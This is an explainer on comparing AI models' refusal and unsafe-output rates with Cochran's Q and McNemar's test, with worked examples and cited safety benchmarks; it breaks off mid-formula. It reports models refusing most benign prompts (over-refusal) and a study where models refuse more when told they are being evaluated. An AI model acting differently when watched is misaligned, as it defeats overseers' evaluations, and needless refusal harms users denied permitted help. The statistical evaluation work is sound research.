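# Comparing the refusal rates of AI models with Cochran's Q, and whether benchmark prompts can count as a random sample

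## How a shared prompt set becomes a table of zeros and ones

Cochran's Q, published by the statistician William Cochran in 1950, tests whether several treatments applied to the same units differ in how often they produce a "yes" rather than a "no". AI safety researchers now use it to compare language models. Each model answers the same list of prompts, a judge marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the test checks whether the models' rates of unsafe answers differ by more than chance would explain.

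Textbooks usually say the test assumes that the units, here the prompts, are a random sample from a larger population. Safety researchers instead write their prompts, or pick them from earlier collections, to cover the harms they care about. How much this matters depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw.

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. A red-team prompt tests whether a model will produce something it should withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some are plain requests, and others are jailbreaks, which wrap the request in a story, a role or other wording that tends to get past the model's safety training. A suite is the fixed list of prompts that every model in a comparison answers.

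A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, which here means that the models are equally prone to unsafe answers. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as uneven as the observed ones if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.01 means that equally safe models would show a spread at least this large about one time in a hundred. It is not the probability that the models are equal. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In the textbook account, chance comes from sampling, because the researcher draws units at random from a population and another draw would have given somewhat different numbers.

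### Refusals and unsafe outputs

A refusal is a response in which the model declines the request, and an unsafe output is one that gives the user harmful content. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can comply with a request and still give a safe response. Suppose a model declines 70 of 100 red-team prompts and complies with the other 30, and 12 of those 30 responses contain harmful content. Its refusal rate is 70% and its unsafe-output rate is 12%. The remaining 18 responses are safe but are not refusals.

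*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) cites earlier work on the StrongREJECT benchmark, which found that many jailbreaks with high reported success yield "empty" answers, in which the model does not refuse but gives little real content. Models also sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material anyway, so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified each answer by what the model did. It put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied 21% of the time, 17% fully and 4% in part. In 39% of the refusals, the models gave some safer help in place of what the user wanted.

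A refusal is the wrong result on some prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 prompts written by biologists. When an ordinary user sends them, models should refuse 398 and answer the other 144. A model that refused all 542 would have a 100% refusal rate but would not help a biology student, even on the 144 prompts it should answer.

The definition of refusal can greatly change the measured rate. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models in May 2026. The prompts come in 47 groups of three, and within each group the task stays the same while the target protein changes. The benign version uses a harmless human protein, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated agent. On identical prompts, the strict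 refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6's high rate doesn't prove good judgement, since it also refused 91.5% of the time on the benign prompts.

Strict refusal covers answers that decline outright or deflect to a different or narrower task. These made up 30.2% of answers across all the models. Another 15.8% were partial compliance, in which the model did the task with caveats and left out substantive parts. Counting those as refusals raises the overall rate to 46.0%, and adding answers that were off-topic, cut short or without content raises it to 47.3%.

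Weidener and colleagues report that counting partial compliance as refusal leaves the overall ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Comparisons between particular models are less stable. On the dual-use prompts, the strict refusal rate was 81.7% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 17.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a gap of about 65 points. But Gemini partially complied another 64.3% of the time, and Grok only 2.1%. Under the wider definition, the rates become 83.8% and 81.3%, and the gap shrinks to 2.5 points.

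The paper defines its headline refusal rate in two ways. The methods section counts outright refusals and non-responsive answers, while the results section counts outright and indirect refusals. The two definitions give similar rates over the whole suite (30.4% and 30.2%), but for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini on the dual-use prompts they give 31.0% and 42.1%.

### The table and its blocks

With a rule in place, the results fit in a table with n rows, one per prompt, and k columns, one per model. A cell holds 1 if the model's answer to that prompt was unsafe and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with six prompts and three models.

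| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe-output rate | 67% | 50% | 17% |

Prompt 1 drew an unsafe answer from every model and prompt 5 drew one from none, so neither helps to tell the models apart. The other four prompts are informative, meaning that at least one model scores 1 and at least one scores 0. A researcher who cares about refusals can code a refusal as 1 instead, since swapping all the zeros and ones leaves Q unchanged.

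Statisticians call the rows blocks and the columns treatments. The terms come from agricultural trials, where experimenters planted every variety of a crop on each of several patches of land. Soil differed from patch to patch, so the fair comparison was between varieties on the same patch. Prompts differ too. Li and colleagues found that models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. If two models answered different lists of prompts, their rates could differ simply because one list had more requests that models tend to refuse.

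Models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 collections of training data and gave them all the same kind of safety training. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often it failed to refuse each one. They correlated these rates across prompts for pairs of models, adjusting for the noise from using only 20 answers per prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for two models that shared their initial training and differed only in the order of examples in safety training, and still 0.779 for models with different training data and separate training runs.

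This correlation makes a shared suite efficient. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 20% of prompts, and each answers 200 randomly drawn prompts. The standard error of the difference between their rates measines how much that difference typically varies by chance. It is 4.0 percentage points if the models answer separate lists, but 2.8 points if they answer the same list and their results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5. An analysis that ignored the pairing would use the larger figure and could miss a real difference.

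The strength of the correlation depends on the suite and the models. The models Chang and colleagues tested were closely related, with about a billion parameters each, and models from different companies may have less in common. Weidener and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Claude models in their panel, with coefficients between −0.23 and −0.33. They also estimated that differences between prompts accounted for only about 2% of the variation in refusals. Many of their models refused almost nothing, so their refusals could vary little from prompt to prompt. Blocking by prompt has little benefit in such a suite, but it also has little downside.

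The columns can also be different conditions for a single model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) applies Q to one model's refusals of the same prompts under five contextual cues, such as one that marks the exchange as an evaluation. It runs the test separately for each model and language, on 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts.

Treating repeated answers to one prompt as if they came from different prompts overstates the evidence. Weidener and colleagues used Q to compare three successive versions of Claude Opus, and they describe each prompt as its own block. Their calculation, however, had 703 rows, because each model answered each prompt five times and they matched the answers by trial number. Their finding still holds when each model's answers to a prompt are reduced to one majority label. Version 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, and the reverse never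 happened.

### Who assigns the zeros and ones

A large comparison produces thousands of answers, and people rarely read them all, so the judge that labels them is usually another AI model. It may be a classifier trained specifically to label answers, or a general chat model with written grading instructions, known as a large language model (LLM) judge. Weidener and colleagues used three LLM judges and took the majority label.

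Gao tested one classifier and three LLM judges on 596 answers already labelled by three human annotators, taking the annotators' majority vote as the truth. Precision is the share of answers marked unsafe that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that the judge marks unsafe. The last column of the table follows from Gao's figures, which imply that the annotators found about 270 of the 596 answers unsafe.

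| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers would give an unsafe-output rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The classifier marks too many answers unsafe, and the LLM judges miss many unsafe ones.

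These LLM judges were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a recall of 6% is weak evidence about the best judges in use. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, and it agreed with human labels about whether the model had complied on 95 of 100 answers. Strong results on ordinary answers may still not carry over to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four models gave under various attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people had labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so this result describes contested cases, while a typical suite also contains many plain refusals, which are easy to mark.

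For a comparison between models, the judge's average accuracy matters less than whether its errors fall equally on every column. Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge that works well on one model's answers can do worse on another's, because models write in different styles. A model can then look safe because the judge tends to miss the kind of harmful answers that model gives.

A judge's errors can make two equally unsafe models look different. Suppose two models both give unsafe answers to the same 200 prompts in a suite of 1,000. The judge never marks a safe answer unsafe, but it catches 90% of the first model's unsafe answers and only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second model surrounds harmful content with disclaimers. The table would then show unsafe rates of about 18% and 12%, when the true rate is 20% for both. If the judge's misses on one model are independent of its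 misses on the other, there will be on average 72 prompts where only the first model has a 1, and 12 where only the second does. Q would be highly significant because of the judge's errors alone.

The general rule is short. Let p be a model's true unsafe-output rate, s the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and f its false-positive rate, the share of safe answers that it marks unsafe. The rate in the table is, on average,

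measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this formula to study comparisons of models made with an imperfect judge. If s and f are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would turn a true gap of 10 points into 8.5. Equal errors therefore make real differences harder to find, but they do not make equally safe models look different. Unequal errors can do that, and they can also hide or reverse a real difference.

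Fiedler had two judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges marked correctness, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same. On the mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the raw marks of one judge, Mistral Large, showed a gap of 4.6 points in the other direction. The same judge's accuracy on the biology questions can be measured with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of negative cases the judge gets right) minus one. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is little better than chance, and a moderately good 0.38 on Qwen's.

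In a follow-up safety experiment, Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. One of the three judges labelled 58% of the answers it saw "non-responsive", although many were long and technical. When non-responsive answers were counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of the time with no system prompt and 77.2% of the time under an instruction to decline anything dangerous, so the instruction appeared to make it more willing to help. Without the non-responsive answers, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the instruction increased refusals, as expected. The problem did not affect the Claude models, because most of their refusals came from a content filter and the researchers coded those as refusals without sending them to the judges. A 1 in the table therefore usually records a filter block for a Claude model, but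 a judgement about the answer's text for DeepSeek.

A scorer's overall accuracy does not show whether its error rate differs between the conditions being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that looked for made-up facts in answers to six versions of a question. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 over all the answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one version to 33.3% for another. On a larger set of answers, the difference between two versions was 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference labels. The evidence is limited because the reference labels came from another AI model and the false-positive rates rest on so few answers that their spread could be due to chance. The 7-point excess in the scorer's measured difference is firmer, with a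 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

The usual remedy is to have people label some of the answers, estimate the judge's errors from those labels and correct the rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method. Each model needs its own labeled answers. In the invented example, dividing each model's measured rate by the judge's sensitivity for that model (18% by 0.9 and 12% by 0.6) recovers the true 20% for both. If the researcher pools the labels and uses the average sensitivity of 75%, the corrected rates are 24% and 16%, and the false gap grows from 6 points to 8. In one case on the biology questions, Fiedler found that a correction with shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

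Estimating error rates separately for each version takes many labels. When Crayton corrected one comparison with error rates from 48 labelled answers per version, the estimated difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to be useful. When the reference rater labelled both sides of the comparison directly, on 300 matched cases, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

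## Computing Cochran's Q and finding which models differ

Once every answer is coded 0 or 1, a researcher can calculate Cochran's Q from the row and column totals alone. Q is large when the models' totals differ more than they usually would by chance.

In an invented example, three models, A, B and C, answer the same 200 prompts. The prompts fall into eight groups according to which models gave an unsafe answer.

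| Models with an unsafe answer | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 140 |
| A, B and C | 20 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 10 |
| C only | 12 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 8 |

Model A gave 30 unsafe answers, B gave 40 and C gave 44, so their unsafe-output rates are 15%, 20% and 22%. The models disagreed on 40 prompts, and only those prompts affect Q.

### The formula

Let k be the number of models and T the total number of unsafe answers. Cj is the column total for model j, and Ri is the row total for prompt i, meaning the number of models that gave an unsafe answer to it. The sign Σ means adding up over all the models or all the prompts. Then

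Q = (k − 1) × (k × ΣCj² − T²) / (k × T − ΣRi²).

In the example, k is 3 and T is 114. The squared column totals are 900, 1,600 and 1,936, which add up to 4,436. In the rows, 26 prompts have one unsafe answer and contribute 1 each, 14 have two and contribute 4 each, and 20 have three and contribute 9 each, for a sum of 262. So

Q = 2 × (3 × 4,436 − 114²) / (3 × 114 − 262) = 2 × 312 / 80 = 7.8.

The p-value is about 0.02.

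### Where the formula comes from

The average column total is 38. Model A's total is 8 below it, B's is 2 above and C's is 6 above. The squares of these deviations add up to 64 + 4 + 36 = 104, which measures how far apart the models are. The bracket in the formula's numerator equals this sum multiplied by k.

Whether 104 is large depends on how large the sum would be by chance. Suppose the models do not differ on any prompt (a stronger condition than having equal rates on average). Then if two of the three models gave an unsafe answer to a prompt, each pair of models was equally likely to be those two. We can therefore randomly shuffle the three results within each row, separately for every row. This keeps the row totals the same but can change the column totals.

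In a row with Ri unsafe answers, each column receives a 1 with probability Ri/k, which is also its mean. A 0/1 result that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which here is Ri(k − Ri)/k². Adding this over the k columns gives Ri(k − Ri)/k for the row. With three models, a prompt with one unsafe answer contributes 1 × 2/3 and a prompt with two contributes 2 × 1/3, so both contribute 2/3.

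The shuffles in different rows are independent, so their contributions add up. Each column total has a mean of T/k, which is 38 in the example, and the expected sum of squared deviations is 40 × 2/3, or about 26.7. The observed sum of 104 is 3.9 times as large. Q is this ratio multiplied by k − 1:

Q = (k − 1) × observed spread / expected spread = 2 × 3.9 = 7.8.

Multiplying by k − 1 puts Q on the scale of a standard reference curve, the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of column totals that can vary freely, which is k − 1 because the totals must add up to T. *Contingency Tables* (Whelan, 2018) gives a simpler case of the same rule. The squared deviations of n normally distributed values from their average have n − 1 degrees of freedom, because the deviations must add up to zero.

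When many prompts are informative, each column total is the sum of many small independent contributions, so it is approximately normally distributed. Q then approximately follows the chi-square distribution. Over all possible shuffles, Q averages exactly k − 1, the mean of that distribution. For three models, Q must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is e^(−Q/2), which is 0.020 when Q is 7.8.

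NAG's *G08ALF*, the manual page for a widely used software routine, states that the test assumes randomly selected blocks, which here are the prompts. However, the shuffling does not depend on how the researcher chose the prompts.

### Prompts on which all the models agree

If no model or every model gave an unsafe answer to a prompt, shuffling that prompt's row changes nothing. The row's contribution Ri(k − Ri)/k is zero, and the row adds the same amount to every column total, so it has no effect on Q. With only the 40 informative prompts, the column totals in the example are 10, 20 and 24, and Q is still 7.8.

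Tate and Brown (1970), in *Note on the cochran Q test*, reported that textbooks and other secondary sources generally presented the test incorrectly, most often because they overlooked this point. The F test from analysis of variance, an alternative to Cochran's Q, does depend on these rows. In the example, F is 3.96 with all 200 prompts and 4.21 with only the 40 informative ones.

An ordinary chi-square test on the totals 30, 40 and 44 treats the 600 answers as if each model had answered a separate list of prompts. It gives a statistic of about 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.18, so it would miss the difference that Q detects. Both tests use the same observed spread of 104, but the spread expected by chance is about 62 for separate lists and about 27 for a shared suite.

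Software may offer Q under another name. Signorell notes in *Cochran's Q test*, the documentation for a function in the statistical language R, that Q is equivalent to the Friedman test, a test based on ranks, applied to zeros and ones. The function removes any block (here, a prompt) with a missing value, so if one model's answer to a prompt is lost, the other models' answers to it are dropped too. A prompt that often makes one model time out could therefore disappear from the comparison, so researchers should report how many prompts they lost and why.

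### When few prompts are informative

With few informative prompts, Q can take only a few values, so the smooth chi-square curve can be a poor approximation. An exact test instead goes through every possible shuffle and counts how many give a Q at least as large as the observed one.

The six-prompt table used earlier to introduce blocks is small enough to calculate an exact p-value by hand. Its four informative prompts can each be shuffled in three ways, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible tables. The observed Q is 3.5, and 24 of the 81 tables give 3.5 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.30. The chi-square approximation gives 0.17. Neither value is significant, but the approximation makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

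The statistics package Genstat has a *QCOCHRAN procedure* that includes an exact test based on Patil's 1975 method. By default, it uses the exact test only if there are fewer than four observations per treatment and fewer than 24 in total, so it would use the chi-square version for the six-prompt table unless the user asked for the exact one. Tate and Brown's point also applies here, because if the models disagree on only five of 1,000 prompts, Q depends only on those five. The number of informative prompts is therefore a better guide than the length of the suite.

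Listing every shuffle soon becomes impractical. The 40 informative prompts in the larger example allow about 12 billion billion tables. The usual solution is to draw some thousands of shuffles at random and use the share that give a Q at least as large as the observed one as the p-value. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* checked 48 Q tests this way, with 10,000 shuffles, and every time reached the same conclusion about significance as with the chi-square approximation. This is reassuring for tables of about 200 prompts, but many of those results were far from the significance threshold, where a small error in the p-value would not change the conclusion.

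### Two models

With two models, Q becomes McNemar's test. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the first model gave an unsafe answer, and c the number on which only the second did. The formula reduces to

Q = (b − c)² / (b + c).

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree. If the models are equally likely to give an unsafe answer to each prompt, every disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often b + c tosses, one for each disagreement, would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, derives the same calculation for medical studies that match each patient with a healthy person. Kartsonaki and Cox (2020), in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, note that comparing two treatments with a logistic model, which works with odds, also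 discards the pairs that agree.

In the example, A alone gave an unsafe answer to 6 prompts and C alone to 20. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 0.009 in 26 fair coin tosses.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) applied the exact McNemar test to small language models with and without an added opening text, such as one that invokes a supreme court. For each model and opening, the test used only the prompts that changed between refusal and compliance. The paper also reported an odds ratio, which in matched data is the number of changes in one direction divided by the number in the other. For A and C, it would be 20/6, or about 3.3.

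### Finding the pairs that differ

A Q of 7.8 is evidence that the three models do not all refuse at the same rate. It does not show which models refuse more, because Q would be the same if A and C exchanged columns. To find out which models differ, researchers usually run McNemar's test on each pair.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Three models make three pairs, and seven models make 21. If none of the models differed and the 21 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 66%. The tests are not independent, because the pairs share models, but the risk is still substantial.

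Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. With three tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Bonferroni's older correction multiplies all three p-values by three, so it is never more likely than Holm's to find a real difference.

| Pair | Unsafe only from the first | Unsafe only from the second | Difference in rates | Exact p | p after Holm |
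|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6 | 20 | 7 points | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| A and B | 8 | 18 | 5 points | 0.076 | 0.15 |
| B and C | 12 | 16 | 2 points | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Only A and C differ significantly. If A and C differ, B must differ from at least one of them, but the suite has too few disagreements to show which.

The choice between the exact and approximate tests matters for A and B. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.076, while the approximate test gives 0.0499, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, if it is run without a continuity correction, which adjusts for counts moving in whole steps. Signorell's sample code for pairwise tests turns this correction off. It also replaces Holm's method with one that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. This is a weaker guarantee than Holm's, so readers need to know which method a paper used.

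Holm's correction by itself limits the chance of any false positive across the pairwise tests, so they can be run even if Q is not significant. Q is most useful as a single test of whether the models differ at all. Occasionally Q is significant but no pair is after correction. The data then support a difference somewhere among the models but don't show which models differ.

In Weidener and colleagues' comparison of Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, the pairwise results clearly show which version differs. Q was 212.43, but that alone doesn't show which versions differ. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on only six of the 703 matched trials, with each refusing in three of them. Versions 4.6 and 4.7 disagreed on 113 trials, and 4.7 was the one that refused in 112 of them.

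The published Q is too high because it counts repeated answers to the same prompt separately. If each model instead gets one label per prompt, based on the majority of its answers, the models differ only on the 23 prompts that version 4.7 alone refused. Q then falls to 46, less than a quarter of the published value but still very strong evidence that the models' refusal rates differ. An exact McNemar test between version 4.7 and any other model, with a split of 23 to 0, gives a p-value of about 0.0000002.

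### Reporting the size of a difference

Q is also a poor measure of how large a difference is. Suppose the researcher adds 800 prompts to the invented suite and all three models answer them safely. Q stays at 7.8 and the p-value stays at 0.02, but the unsafe-output rates of A and C fall to 3.0% and 4.4%, and the gap between them shrinks from 7 percentage points to 1.4. The odds ratio also stays at 3.3 because, like Q, it leaves out the prompts on which the models agree.

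If every count in the original table doubled, the rates would stay the same but Q would double to 15.6. Two studies can therefore have the same Q but very different gaps between models, or the reverse. A useful report gives each model's rate, the difference in percentage points and the number of disagreements in each direction, as well as the p-value.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the data fix the difference, if one treats the prompts as random draws from a larger set. For n prompts, the simplest version, known as the Wald interval, is

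(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

The interval runs from 2.1 to 11.9 points for A and C, and from just above 0 to 9.9 points for A and B. The interval for A and B excludes zero, although the exact test for the same pair gave a p-value of 0.076. The interval relies on the normal approximation, and with only 26 disagreements, the error in that approximation matters.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against such approximations on small benchmarks. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, calculated intervals from the results and counted how often these contained the true value. For a single model and 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. When two models answered the same questions, both the standard intervals and those from the bootstrap, which resamples the questions, also contained the true value much less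 often than they should on small tests.

The problem is most obvious for very safe models. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 50 prompts, the standard interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate, runs from 0% to about 7%. To compare two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

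Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a minimum number of questions for the approximation to be safe, since this depends on the data. They studied intervals for rates and differences, not Q itself, but the chi-square version of Q relies on the same kind of approximation. Their warning matters most for results by category. With a suite of 500 prompts, a separate test for each of ten types of harm would have about 50 prompts, and perhaps only a handful of informative ones.

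### Refusals under five test cues

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, published in October 2026, examines whether models refuse more when a prompt suggests that they are being tested. The columns are cues, not models, and a 1 stands for a refusal.

The researchers drew 199 harmful prompts at random from an existing collection, so the textbook assumption about blocks holds for that collection. They translated the prompts from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They also used 200 benign prompts that already existed in all six languages. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters answered each prompt once under each cue. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so in principle a repeat would give the same answer.

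Every cue began by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. The baseline stopped there. The other four added one of these notes:

- the provider logs responses to improve the service
- an AI safety team logs and reviews responses
- the conversation is a formal safety evaluation
- a configuration tag that marks the session as a safety evaluation

Four models and six languages give 24 tables of harmful prompts and 24 of benign ones. After Holm's correction within each set, Q was significant in 23 of the harmful-prompt tables and 7 of the benign-prompt tables. Without the correction, it would have been significant in 13 of the benign-prompt tables.

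The largest Q, 85.9, came from Qwen3-32B in Tamil, where the refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 64.8% at the baseline to 88.4% under the explicit evaluation notice. The only table of harmful prompts without a significant result was for Gemma-3-27B in Telugu, with a Q of 4.0. That model already refused 91.5% of the prompts at the baseline, which left little room for an increase.

A comparison with fewer informative prompts can have a larger Q. Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts in Kannada changed on 14 prompts and Q was 27.2, while Qwen2.5-72B's refusals of benign prompts in Telugu changed on 38 and Q was 7.4. Q depends on how uneven the column totals are, and changes in opposite directions cancel in those totals. Relative to the baseline, the explicit notice added ten refusals and removed none for Gemma, but added 11 and removed 11 for Qwen.

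To find out which cues mattered, the researchers tested only two of the ten possible pairs of cues in each table, which kept the number of tests down. The explicit notice raised refusals of harmful prompts above the baseline in all 24 tables, by 13.8 percentage points on average, and 23 of the increases were significant after correction.

The other comparison was between the note about a safety team and the note about ordinary logging. The safety-team note also raised refusals in all 24 tables, by an average of 4.6 points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7), but the increase was significant after correction in only four. The average is better evidence of the cue's effect than the number of significant results, because small effects in the same direction can be convincing together even when few are significant alone. The tables share the same underlying prompts, so they are not 24 independent confirmations,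 and the interval allows for this by resampling whole prompts.

### Seven models on 185 coding tasks

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) used Q in its more usual role, to compare models. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote Python programs for 185 tasks. A program scored 1 if it passed all of its task's hidden tests. Each model could revise a program once if the program failed a separate set of visible tests.

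Success rates ranged from 77.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 98.9% for GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Q was 121.7 with 6 degrees of freedom, far larger than chance would produce. Twelve of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly in exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction. GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 9.7 to 21.6 percentage points lower than those of the other six models.

Siddeeq and colleagues report these differences in percentage points with intervals, which makes the results much easier to use than Q alone. A reader can't tell from a Q of 121.7 whether the models differed by five points or twenty. GPT-4o, for instance, solved 11.9 points fewer tasks than GPT-5.6-sol, with an interval from 7.0 to 16.8.

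The two leading models each solved 183 tasks, and each solved two that the other missed. With only four disagreements, no split could have been significant, since even 4 to 0 has an exact p-value of 0.125. Claude Sonnet 5 solved every task that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved and 14 more. This difference of 7.6 percentage points remained significant after correction.

The overall test also doesn't show which tasks the models differ on. The gap between the best and worst model was 9.5 percentage points on data processing and 40 on software testing. The testing category has only 15 tasks, so 40 points is six tasks. Siddeeq and colleagues present the category results as descriptive.

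Grading errors had a large effect on the comparison. The researchers checked the reference solutions and tests for 135 of the tasks and regraded the same stored programs with the corrected versions, which changed 9% of the pass or fail labels. The average success rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points. Corrections that balance out over the whole table can still change the column totals, and therefore Q.

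Siddeeq and colleagues also ran every model with a second system prompt that stressed security, and compared the two conditions with McNemar's test. None of the seven models showed a significant change in success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 169 tasks under each prompt, but not the same 169. Its gains and losses were therefore equal, which gives the least possible evidence of a difference in McNemar's test, even though the change of prompt affected which tasks the model could solve.

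## What "no difference" means when prompts are a random sample

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same success rate under both system prompts but different results on some tasks. Cochran's Q gives a correct p-value when the models do not differ on any prompt, but most people who compare models want to know whether they differ on average.

### Two null hypotheses

Let pij be the probability that model j gives an unsafe answer to prompt i. It can be strictly between 0 and 1 because most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next.

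Under the same-probability null, all k models have the same chance of an unsafe answer on each prompt:

pi1 = pi2 = … = pik for every prompt i.

Under the equal-average null, only the averages have to match. If E stands for the average over the population of prompts, then

E(pi1) = E(pi2) = … = E(pik).

The first hypothesis implies the second, but the second can be true when the first is false. Here is an invented population in which three kinds of prompt are equally common.

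| Kind of prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Encoded text | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Plain request | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three models give unsafe answers 30% of the time, but C is three times as likely as the others to fail on encoded text and a third as likely to fail on role-play.

An evaluator usually cares about the equal-average null. A company choosing the safest of three models wants to know whether one has a lower unsafe-output rate, and in this population none does. The same-probability null is rarely plausible for models from different developers. Under greedy decoding every probability is 0 or 1, so a single prompt on which two models disagree disproves it. The same-probability null suits a narrower question, such as whether compressing a model changed its behaviour on any prompt.

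### When shuffling is exact

If a researcher draws every prompt independently at random from the population, as the textbooks require, then the rows of the table are also independent draws.

The shuffling behind Q treats every rearrangement of a row as equally likely. This is correct if the models are interchangeable, meaning that "unsafe from A only" is as common in the population as "unsafe from B only" or "unsafe from C only", and "unsafe from A and B only" is as common as the same result for any other pair. The same-probability null guarantees this if the models answer each prompt independently of one another, but the equal-average null doesn't guarantee it even then.

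With two models, equal rates and interchangeability are the same condition, because each holds exactly when "A only" and "B only" are equally common. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* accordingly treats McNemar's statistic as a test of equal rates.

Three models can have equal rates without being interchangeable. Suppose A and B are copies that always give the same answer, and C is a different model with the same average rate. On an informative prompt, either C alone is unsafe or A and B are unsafe and C is safe, and these two patterns are equally likely.

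With four informative prompts, the shuffling test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when all four show the same pattern. Q is then 8, and 3 of the 81 possible shuffles reach that value, so the p-value is 0.037. But all four prompts share a pattern with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The test, which is meant to be exact, therefore gives a false alarm 12.5% of the time instead of at most 5%.

Bugni, Bunting and Ren (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data*. They studied data that follow the same units over several periods, and asked whether outcomes have the same distribution in every period. The periods correspond to models here, and for yes/no outcomes this is the equal-average null. Shuffling within units is valid at any sample size if the periods are interchangeable. If they aren't, it is still valid in large samples for two periods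 but can fail for three or more.

They also simulated three periods that had equal distributions but were not interchangeable. At a nominal 5% level, the ordinary shuffling test rejected the true null hypothesis 12.7% of the time with 30 units and 13.0% with 480, so a larger sample did not lower the false positive rate.

### How unequal correlations change Q

The chi-square version of Q has the same problem. With many randomly drawn prompts and equal average rates, Q approximately follows the distribution of a weighted sum,

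w1 × Z1² + w2 × Z2² + … + wk−1 × Zk−1²,

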